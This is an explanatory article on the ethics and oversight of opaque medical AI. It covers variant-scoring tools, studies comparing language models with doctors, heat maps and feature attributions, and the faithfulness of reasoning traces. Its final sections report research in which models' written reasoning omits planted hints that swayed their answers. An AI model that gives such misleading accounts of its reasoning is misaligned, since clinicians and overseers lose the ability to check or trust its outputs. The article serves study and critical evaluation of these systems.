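# Ethics and oversight of AI in genetics and medicine when people cannot check its reasoning

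## What does it mean that people cannot check a machine's medical reasoning?

Hospitals and genetic laboratories use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, suggest diagnoses and estimate whether a change in a person's DNA causes disease. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that no person can follow how they get from input to output, even with full access to the system. The ethical debate concerns what doctors and laboratories may do with such outputs, and what they owe to patients whose treatment depends on them.

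Suppose, for example, that a laboratory sequences the DNA of a sick child and finds a rare variant, a difference from the reference sequence that geneticists use for comparison. It is a missense variant, which swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. Such a swap can disable the protein or have no effect, and no published case describes this one. The analyst looks it up in AlphaMissense, a program from Google DeepMind that scores missense variants from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.564 count as likely pathogenic (disease-causing) and scores below 0.34 as likely benign. The child's variant scores 0.93, but neither the laboratory staff nor the people who built the program could explain why.

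Such high scores are sometimes badly wrong. *Making sense of missense* (Molotkov, Mardis and Artomov, 2024) describes a study of the gene *IRF6* in which AlphaMissense rated 15 of 18 variants pathogenic, although experiments had shown all 18 to be harmless. The reasons remain unclear, partly because nobody can interpret a model of that size. Researchers did find a pattern in the errors for *CPA1*, a gene involved in pancreatitis. AlphaMissense often rated variants pathogenic when they destroyed the protein's main function, but in this gene such variants are typically harmless, because damage to a protein does not always cause disease. Researchers found this pattern by comparing the scores with what they knew about the gene and the disease, not by examining the model.

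Geneticists call the child's variant a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), meaning that the evidence does not show whether it causes disease. VUS are very common. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* compared the program's labels for 5,845 variants with classifications under the guidelines of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, under which 4,085 were VUS. The two methods agreed on only 1,887 variants, mostly because AlphaMissense gave definite labels to about nine in ten of the VUS and placed only 403 in its own uncertain band. There was no settled answer to compare those definite labels with, so most of the disagreement does not show that the program was wrong.

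### How the output comes about

AlphaMissense is a deep network, a program that turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (such as replacing negative sums with zero) and passes the new numbers on. The last layer produces the score. Engineers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. They start with random weights, run the network on an example, measure how far the output is from the target and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with a huge number of examples.

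Large networks hold millions or billions of weights, and a single weight rarely stands for anything a biologist would recognise. AlphaMissense draws on protein sequences, the three-dimensional shape of the protein and how far evolution has conserved each position, as Molotkov and colleagues explain. It did not learn from expert verdicts on which variants cause disease. Its weights may contain an equivalent of "this position holds the protein together", but nobody can point to a line of code where that rule is written.

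A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is also a deep network. It takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a written diagnosis takes hundreds of rounds. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace. The model produces the trace with the same weights and the same word-by-word procedure as the answer. The trace may not fully reflect what produced the answer, even though a doctor can read it and it looks like the explanation that the bare score of 0.93 lacks. Researchers have to measure how far it does, which they call its faithfulness.

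### Where the opacity comes from

People call a system a black box for several unrelated reasons. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) lists three: a company or government conceals how the system works, the user lacks the technical knowledge to understand it, or its mathematics does not match how people reason. A company can fix the first problem by publishing how the system works, and a regulator can require it to do so. Users can address the second by taking a course in machine learning or asking a colleague who has taken one.

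Technical training and full access to the model do not remove this mismatch. A geneticist with a doctorate in machine learning and every weight in AlphaMissense could recompute the score of 0.93 exactly, but the calculation would be too long for anyone to take in, and she would still have no explanation of the score. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) similarly argues that even the designers of deep networks, who have the best access to them, cannot scrutinise the reasoning behind individual outputs. A rule that forces companies to disclose their models may be worth having for other reasons, but it would not solve this part of the problem.

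Philosophers had already encountered this problem in computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to X at time t if X does not know, at t, every element of the process that matters for knowledge of its result. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements. A heart monitor is epistemically opaque to a medical student until she reads the manual, whereas a large neural network is essentially opaque to any human being.

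The definition leaves unclear which elements matter. Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that if we divide the computation into a few large pieces, a scientist can know them all, so the process is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. One proposed fix is to call a process opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart finds this too narrow and instead defines a method as opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

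His version seems more useful for medicine. A geneticist who reruns AlphaMissense on a second computer has good evidence that the calculation is correct, but she still does not understand why the variant scores high. Treating opacity as a matter of degree also allows comparisons, say between a network and a ten-item risk checklist. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, questions a different part of Humphreys's account. He argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the observer's limits, so better-trained observers would not remove it.

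The child's score is also opaque in two ways, a distinction that Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring take from Anders Søgaard. A network has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why it gives a particular output for a particular input, such as 0.93 for this variant. It has training opacity when they cannot say how the training data led to its weights, for instance which proteins led the network to treat this position as fragile. Inference opacity comes from the network's size, since nobody can hold millions of weights in short-term memory. Training opacity arises because the learning process is sensitive to tiny changes in the data, even to the order of the examples. If a batch of training data turned out to be faulty, nobody could tell by inspecting the network which patients' scores the fault had altered. The engineers would have to retrain the network and compare the scores.

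Even if people could follow a machine's computation, they might still be unable to explain its result. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* (Goisauf and Cano Abadía, 2022), a review of 56 papers, calls this problem explanatory opacity. A system may find a pattern that current medical knowledge cannot explain, and computer science cannot supply the missing medical knowledge.

### What a reviewer can still check

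People can check a machine's medical output in three ways. They can check the *answer* by confirming one output independently, the *reasoning* by following the steps that led to it, and the *record* by measuring how often past outputs were right. Opacity blocks only the check on reasoning, and medicine has often done without that. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. The other two checks are much more useful for some decisions than for others.

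An AI system may label a photograph of a mole malignant without giving reasons, but a dermatologist can take a biopsy, and a pathologist can check the label independently by examining the tissue under a microscope. Over time, the biopsies also provide a record of how often the system is right. This record is incomplete because doctors seldom remove moles that look harmless and that the system also labels harmless, so the cancers the system misses are found late.

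When an ordinary calculator works out a child's drug dose by multiplying the child's weight by a figure from a reference book, the pharmacist can follow every step: 20 kilograms at 15 milligrams per kilogram makes 300 milligrams. If a neural network recommends 300 milligrams, she can check the answer with the same sum, but this doesn't show her how the network reached it. She can also check a sum that a language model writes out, but that sum may not be what produced the answer. Her own sum will catch a tenfold error. It helps much less when the network recommends an unusual dose because of a pattern in the child's data that the formula ignores, which is the case in which a network might be worth having. She then has to rely on the network's track record, or give the dose and measure the drug level in the child's blood afterwards.

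For variants in protein-coding genes, a laboratory can sometimes run a test nearly as direct as a biopsy. *Biochemical characterization of aspartylglucosaminidase missense variants of unclear significance* reports a variant that AlphaMissense scored at 0.278, in the likely benign range. The researchers produced the altered enzyme in cultured cells, found that it had only 20 to 30 per cent activity, and classified the variant as pathogenic.

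More than 98 per cent of observed human genetic variation is non-coding (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). Non-coding variants do not alter the code for a protein, but they can change when, where and how much of it the body makes. AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, takes in a stretch of a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements along it. To score a variant, it makes these predictions with and without the change and calculates the difference.

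All three checks are weak here. Nobody can follow the reasoning across a million letters of DNA. Researchers can test the answer in cultured cells, as *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* did for a blood-group gene. But non-coding regulatory variants may act in one tissue and not in another, and doctors will not take a sample of a living child's brain to check. An experiment that confirms a change in gene activity also does not show whether a change of that size makes anyone ill.

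AlphaGenome matched or beat the best rival models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects, but this ranking does not show how often its predictions are correct. In 17,675 cases where a variant was known to affect a gene's activity, Avsec and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.50 between predicted and measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation fell to 0.10 when they ignored the direction of the effect and compared only its size. A laboratory could reasonably put some trust in the predicted direction of a change, but very little in its predicted size.

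A program's accuracy on one gene is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In a trial on the gene *BMPR2*, *Adaptation of ACMG/AMP Guidelines for Clinical Classification of BMPR2 Variants* found that AlphaMissense agreed with an expert panel on 12 of 15 variants. On *IRF6*, it was right about 3 of 18. The standards differed (expert judgement for *BMPR2*, experiments on harmless variants for *IRF6*) and both samples are tiny, but a laboratory that knew only the program's average performance would have had no warning of the *IRF6* result. Turning a raw score into calibrated evidence takes separate work.

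The usual safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve the AI's output before it takes effect. Some of the papers that Goisauf and Cano Abadía reviewed recommend that radiologists stay in this role as partners of the machine, and one warns that the risks are greater in poor regions, where there may be no local radiologist to veto the result. However, a person's approval adds little if they have no way to check the output. A dermatologist can order a biopsy to check the label on a mole, but a geneticist approving a non-coding score may have no experiment available and no record for that gene.

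### Why this is harder in medicine than in film recommendation

Film recommendation services also use neural networks, and few people mind that nobody can explain the suggestions, because a bad one wastes an evening at most and the viewer soon notices. Opacity may also do little harm in research. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that scientists can reach justified discoveries with opaque models because the model is only one part of a wider process. For example, a biologist can treat a model's score as a hint and spend two years testing it.

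The child's doctor cannot wait two years. If a variant is wrongly called "benign", the patient can miss early treatment, which Molotkov and colleagues note may prevent irreversible tissue damage. A false "pathogenic" result can lead a healthy adult to have an organ removed as a precaution. Because families share variants, the same mistake can affect siblings and children who never asked for a test. If the disease appears late in life, decades may pass before anyone notices the mistake.

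A doctor, unlike a streaming service, also has a duty of care. She must use reasonable skill in the patient's interest, and the patient can fairly ask for her reasons. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring describe three problems that the philosopher Maya Krishnan has identified in the debate. If a clinician cannot understand how a system reached its output, she may have no justification for accepting it, she may fail to notice that bias has distorted it, and she has no rational way to settle a disagreement with the system. They add that information about a system's reliability can help with such problems even if its reasoning remains hidden.

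That seems right for the first difficulty, at least where a good record exists, though people disagree about whether accuracy alone makes it morally acceptable to rely on a program. It helps less with the third. If the child's symptoms do not fit the gene in which the laboratory found the variant, a strong record gives the doctor a reason to take the 0.93 seriously, but she cannot tell from it whether the program is wrong or she has misread the child.

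## How does AI now compare with doctors at medical reasoning?

When a doctor and a program disagree about a patient, it helps to know which is right more often. In several careful comparisons published in 2026, language models beat doctors on most of the written and simulated cases, but a large trial with real patients in Kenya gave a less clear result.

### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of clinicians with o1-preview, a language model OpenAI released in September 2024. *Science* published the study in April 2026 and the new title omitted the word "superhuman". Five of the six experiments used prepared cases, and the clinicians' scores came from earlier studies of the same cases. The sixth used hospital records and the full version of the model, o1, which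 newer models have since overtaken.

The figures below come from the preprint, except those for emergency patients, which come from the *Science* version as reported by epocrates, a reference service for doctors. Attending physicians are fully qualified, and residents are still in training.

| Task | Cases | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 143 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | Correct diagnosis on its list in 78.3% | No comparison group |
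| Writing up the reasoning | 20 teaching cases in four stages | Full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups | Full marks on 28 of 80 (attending physicians) and 16 of 80 (residents) |
| Planning care | 5 cases, with a marking scheme from 25 experts | Median score 86% | Median score 34% |
| Diagnosing unpublished cases | 6 | Median score 97% | Median score 74% |
| Estimating the probability of disease | 5 from primary care | Similar to the older GPT-4, and nearer the reference range than people on one test | 553 practitioners |
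| Second opinions on emergency patients | 76 | Correct or nearly correct at triage in 67.1% | 50.0% and 55.3% (two attending physicians) |

The model's lead was largest in writing up reasoning and in planning care. A high mark for a write-up means that it reads like good clinical reasoning, but doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The care-planning result is based on five cases, each answered once by the model. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter responding to the study, argues that the gap cannot be clearly attributed to the model being better than the doctors. A marking scheme that awards points item by item may favour long answers, and a language model can easily list many items.

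Other results were weaker. The difference on the six unpublished cases was not statistically significant. On the teaching cases, the model listed a median of 92 per cent of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, but this was not significantly more than the doctors listed. Brodeur and colleagues nonetheless claimed in the preprint that the model showed superhuman performance in every experiment, which is a stronger claim than their statistics support.

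Some of the published cases may also have been in the model's training data. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's accuracy on cases from before and after its training data ended. It got 79.8 per cent of the earlier cases right and 73.5 per cent of the later ones, a gap that chance could easily explain.

The emergency experiment was the closest to ordinary practice. The team picked patients at random from two weeks of admissions at a Boston hospital and used the notes written at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and two attending physicians read the same notes and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians first determined each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, then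 scored the lists without knowing who had written them. For more than four in five lists, they said they could not tell whether a doctor or the model was the author.

At triage, the model was right or nearly right for 67.1 per cent of the 76 patients, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 per cent for the two physicians. Its lead shrank as the notes grew longer. When patients were admitted, the model scored 79.7 per cent in the preprint's set of 79 patients, and the physicians scored 75.9 and 68.4 per cent.

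That advantage is real, but the comparison was narrow. Both physicians were specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency doctors, and they gave opinions on patients they could not see. The sample included only patients the hospital admitted, so it doesn't show how often the model would raise a false alarm about someone who could safely go home. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, added that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly people, for example, or those with unusual symptoms.

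### MIRA, an autonomous system in a simulated hospital

In the Boston experiment, o1 worked from notes that nurses and doctors had already written. MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), which Dyke Ferber and colleagues described in *Nature* in June 2026, must collect the information itself. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) explains that the researchers rebuilt more than 500 real emergency cases in a simulated hospital. MIRA questions a virtual patient, orders and interprets tests, prescribes drugs and decides whether to admit the patient, choosing from over 85,000 possible actions. A second AI system plays the patient and reveals only what the medical record contains.

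Doctors worked through 311 of these cases under the same conditions. MIRA reached the documented diagnosis in 87.8 per cent of them, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Four experienced specialists reached it in 78.1 per cent, and a mixed group of residents and specialists in 71.1 per cent. Specialists who did not know the source of the recommendations found no dangerous drug interactions among MIRA's prescriptions, and the system did not miss any patient who needed admission. However, Ferber and colleagues reported that it departed from best practice for a small share of patients.

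In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Xing raised two doubts about MIRA's headline accuracy figure. First, MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the doctors, so it may have done better partly because it had more information. The figure doesn't account for the expense, delay and false alarms those extra tests would cause. Second, MIRA's lead came mainly from conditions that tests identify clearly, such as appendicitis, where it scored 98.6 per cent. On pneumonia, which is much more common in emergency departments, it scored 72.4 per cent and the doctors were close behind. The cases also came from a public dataset, so the underlying language models may have been trained on some of them.

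In the same issue of *Nature*, Google researchers compared their system AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scripted cases, with actors as patients. Specialists rated AMIE's plan for the first visit appropriate in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the physicians. Xing pointed out that in an earlier study with real patients, doctors had produced more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE.

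Both systems run on old models. MIRA uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and AMIE uses Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the Google researchers tested the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did nearly as well without AMIE's specialised set-up as with it. Current models would therefore probably score higher on the same cases than these systems did.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from a medical reference manual, revealing each case step by step. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reported that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time once it had all the information. The models did far worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider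 before the test results are in, with failure rates that often exceeded 80 per cent.

According to Rao and colleagues, the models settle on one answer too early, which they call premature convergence, while doctors keep several possibilities open and revise them. This matters because a doctor who has stopped considering a disease will not order the test for it.

However, the 80 per cent figure depends heavily on the scoring. A model failed a question if its list left out even one correct diagnosis or included even one wrong one, so the failure rate alone does not show that the lists were too short. Average accuracy across all questions was between 81 and 90 per cent, and in a regression, accuracy on differential diagnosis questions was only 8 percentage points lower than on questions about which tests to order. The researchers left optional reasoning settings switched off. They tested no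 doctors, so nobody knows how many would have passed by the same standard.

Brodeur and colleagues gave high marks to any list that contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it. This is a much easier test than listing every condition a doctor ought to rule out, so a model can score well and still miss some of them. Doctors could sensibly use a model's list to add to their own, but it would be unwise to treat it as complete.

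Most of these tests also used only text. A doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating, press on a painful abdomen or notice that a frightened relative is answering every question. Someone had put such observations into words before o1 read the notes. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Thomas Buckley, one of the study's lead authors, said that models were still very far from reproducing everything a physician does when reasoning about a patient.

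Part of this gap may close soon. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, tested a model on four simulated emergencies that required it to interpret text, sound and images in real time, and it stabilised the virtual patients. Several of the models in Rao's study scored higher on questions with images than on those without. However, tests on virtual patients still cannot show whether a system would notice something that nobody thought to include in the simulation.

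### What happened to patients in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured how AI support for clinicians affects patients. Their trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. They all used the same electronic record system, but a random half also received advice from GPT-4o as they typed their notes and were free to ignore it.

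An expert panel reviewed 2,000 of the visits. The odds that a clinical officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI support, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same clinics, found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

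Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of them and 2.0 per cent of the other group. After adjustment for differences among clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were lower with AI support (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so chance could explain the difference. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

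The advice may still have helped. Treatment failure was rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect, and they estimated that a trial measuring deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients. The clinical officers also often did not follow the advice. In 1,000 cases where the system issued its most serious alert, they followed the advice fully in only 195, although the panel judged more than nine in ten of the alerts safe and appropriate.

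The panel's ratings may also have overstated the benefit. AI support led to fuller notes, and the panel judged the diagnoses from those notes. A diagnosis can look more appropriate when the note explains it better, even if the patient receives the same treatment. The researchers separately measured whether antibiotics and malaria drugs were prescribed correctly and found no clear improvement.

### Why experts cannot mark a system that is better than they are

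Most of these studies used expert judgement as the standard for correct answers. Physicians settled the final diagnoses in Boston, 25 experts produced the marking scheme for the care-planning cases, and MIRA's score depends on the diagnoses hospital staff documented. This works well while machines are clearly worse than experts, because nearly every disagreement is then the machine's mistake. It stops working once machines are as good as experts, because a disagreement could then be the experts' mistake.

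Suppose that a panel of doctors diagnoses 100 patients and gets 90 right. A new system gets 95 right, and its five mistakes concern different patients from the panel's ten, so the two disagree about 15 patients. If researchers use the panel's answers as the key, the system scores 85 per cent instead of 95. A second system that copied the panel's answers, including all ten mistakes, would score 100 per cent. The less accurate system would therefore rank higher, and asking the panel again would not reveal the error.

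Settling who was right about the 15 patients requires evidence independent of both the panel and the system, such as a biopsy, a later laboratory result or the course of the disease. In this case, that evidence would show that the system was right about ten patients and the panel about five.

The Boston experiment partly avoids the problem, because the reviewers knew what later happened to each patient and so could fairly judge a model and two doctors who saw only the triage notes. But if the model correctly named a disease that the hospital never discovered, the reviewers would have marked the model down. The experiment can therefore show that o1 did better than two individual doctors, but not that it did better than the hospital's own final diagnosis.

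Independent outcomes have weaknesses too. A disease nobody suspected may never appear in the record, as with the harmless-looking moles that nobody removes. Treatment can also make the original diagnosis hard to check. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics for suspected pneumonia and the patient recovers, the patient may have had a viral infection that would have cleared up anyway. For treatment decisions there may be no single right answer, since two patients with the same disease can reasonably want different things. Researchers then have to compare groups of patients, as Agweyu and colleagues did, and even a trial of that size may not settle the question.

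### What AI has and has not done better than doctors

The evidence that AI can outperform doctors is strongest for diagnosis from a written record. o1 outperformed doctors on real notes from Boston, with the largest advantage when the least information was available. MIRA outperformed them in a simulation where it gathered its own information. I expect current models to beat individual doctors by more when the doctors have the same notes and cannot see the patient, since the models in both studies are from 2024.

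None of these studies shows that AI can replace the doctor who examines the patient, or that patients recover more often when a model makes the decisions. The Kenyan trial tested AI advice to clinicians, so its uncertain result does not show how well a model would do alone. A higher average score also does not show that a model is safer for every group of patients, and the Boston sample was too small to test this.

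In genetics there is often no human performance to compare with, since no geneticist could make AlphaGenome's predictions unaided.

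## Do explanations and written reasoning let a clinician check an AI system?

A clinician who doubts an AI system's answer will want to know the reasons for it. Software for scans and risk scores often adds a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the system has reached its output, and language models produce reasoning traces. Both can be useful to clinicians, but either can look convincing and still leave out what actually produced the output.

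### How heat maps and feature attributions work

A heat map, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay on a scan that marks the areas that most influenced the system's output. One common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker, then colours the most influential pixels red. If a network labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" and the lower left lung is red, the radiologist knows that this area influenced the label most, but not what the network detected there.

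Programs that work from a list of measurements often come with feature attributions instead. A popular method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), takes the difference between the output for a patient and the program's average output, and divides it among the inputs. Suppose a simple program scores variants by whether evolution has conserved the position and whether the position is buried inside the protein.

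| What the program knows about the variant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.30 (its average) |
| The position is conserved | 0.50 |
| The position is buried | 0.40 |
| Both facts | 0.90 |

SHAP divides 0.60 between the two facts. Conservation adds 0.20 if the program is given it first and 0.50 if it is given it second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 0.35. Burial adds 0.10 or 0.40, which averages 0.25. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the result.

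These attributions add up correctly, but they don't show how the program combines the two facts. Half of the increase appears only when the program has both. A different program that always added 0.35 for conservation and 0.25 for burial would have exactly the same SHAP values for this variant. If the laboratory left out its information about burial as unreliable, the first program would give 0.50 and the second 0.65. A geneticist could not have predicted this difference from the attributions.

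### The case against post hoc explanations

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interpretable systems from explainable ones. People can follow the calculation of an interpretable system, such as a short decision tree. An explainable system makes decisions with an opaque model, and developers add a simpler model to explain them. They fit the simpler model to the opaque model's outputs rather than to the original patient data. The simpler model can closely match those outputs but calculate them differently, so the reasons it offers may not be the ones that caused the prediction. Babic and colleagues call what the user gains "ersatz understanding".

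For example, a network might learn to recognise X-rays from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds. A simple model based on temperature and age could reproduce most of the network's predictions, because very ill patients often have a fever. A doctor given the simple model as an explanation would read that fever raised the patient's risk and would not learn that the network relied on the type of scanner.

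This objection applies less directly to heat maps that use the network's own calculations. However, Hatherley and colleagues describe a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. A doctor looking at such a map could not tell that the model had learned nothing.

Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation. Explanations may also mislead people investigating a mistake by pointing them to a plausible cause that played no part in it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised explainable AI in *The Lancet Digital Health* the same year. As Hatherley and colleagues summarise one of their points, an explanation of how a model reached its output does not show that the output is right. For example, an accurate account of the scanner shortcut would give the doctor a reason to reject the prediction.

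For most diagnostic systems, Babic and colleagues would rather regulators ask for good clinical trials than for explanations. They make an exception for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where fairness may justify using an interpretable model even if it is less accurate.

### The reply, and what happens when clinicians use explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that they can still be useful. Doctors' explanations of their own judgements often do not match the mental process behind them either, and other clinicians routinely rely on those explanations. Scientists also learn from models that are literally false, such as idealisations. In one experiment, explanations made people better at predicting how a system's output would change when its inputs changed, which is a practical kind of understanding.

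They also think an explanation can help justify a decision when clinicians combine it with other information, such as who built the system, how its developers looked for bias and where it is known to fail. Hospitals could discourage clinicians from accepting outputs too readily by making them record their own judgement, or wait thirty seconds, before they see the system's advice.

The comparison with doctors is fair up to a point, since it would be odd to demand more of software than of people. But a colleague can ask a doctor what would change her mind. Hatherley and colleagues concede in a note that a false reason is a poor guide to action. In their example, a manager says he is rejecting a project for lack of money when he is really worried about his own role, so finding the money would not change his decision. Similarly, a doctor who corrects a wrong blood result that an explanation named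 as important might expect the risk score to fall, and it might not. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users rerun a system with altered inputs, which would show directly whether the score falls.

Experiments with clinicians have had mixed results. In a 2023 *JAMA* trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed written cases with the help of AI, and explanations did not protect them from a biased model. Hatherley and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and others, in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heat maps than with the AI output alone. With heat maps, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. These findings are compatible, because heat maps could help on average with a good model and still fail to expose a biased one.

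In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system that predicts risks for kidney patients and pregnant women and lists the factors behind each prediction. The 16 clinicians in the study felt more confident and found the work less demanding with the system, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as without it. That is a poor result for a safety measure, though so small a study could easily miss a modest improvement in accuracy.

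The type of task may explain why Senoner found a benefit and Zhu did not. A heat map shows a radiologist which patch of lung to examine. She can then check the answer herself, and it hardly matters for that purpose whether the map captures how the network reached it. A kidney specialist who reads that a low protein level raised a patient's risk already has the laboratory result, and cannot check what will happen to the patient.

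### Tests of whether reasoning traces are faithful

A reasoning trace has one advantage over a post hoc explanation. The model writes the trace before the answer, so the trace can influence the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions a trace must meet to count as a faithful explanation. Each step has to matter to the conclusion, the conclusion has to depend on the steps, the trace has to include every important cause, and the reasoning has to be sound. The last condition is debatable, as they partly admit, because a trace could accurately reflect a model's bad reasoning.

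Most tests of faithfulness plant a cause for a model's answer and check whether the trace mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or one hidden in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, so a faithful trace should have mentioned it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude's traces mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. The traces that left the hint out were longer than the others, so length is not a reliable sign that a trace discloses what influenced the answer.

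Young repeated the test on 12 mostly newer models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking text but in 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A clinician whose software displays only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgements.

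These percentages depend heavily on the method. Chua and Evans ran a similar test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues also report other researchers' warning that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness.

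Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about written reasoning. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 made claims that depended on the written reasoning reflecting what the model had done.

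### Reasoning traces on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each step of a model's reasoning had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted part at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10 per cent of the steps.

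This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question described a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A doctor who didn't know about the hair could still reach the right diagnosis, but that wouldn't show that the hair played no part in her reasoning when she did know about it.

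The same researchers also added a hint that named a wrong answer. The models chose that answer in 74 to 85 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51 per cent of cases, but Claude chose the wrong answer about as often as the others. In a hospital, a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis could have a similar effect. A doctor who pastes in the letter and asks a model for an independent opinion may get back the first doctor's guess with a new argument for it. She can check that argument for false statements, but the letter may have influenced the answer even if the explanation does not mention it.

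Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, examined 14 models with a wider range of tests. In one test, they changed a clinical detail in the question, such as "reports fever" to "does not report fever", "mild" to "severe", or a child's age to an old person's. Across the 11 models whose reasoning traces they could study, the change did not appear in the trace and the answer stayed the same in 72.9 per cent of cases. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", one model's trace was still about the acute form.

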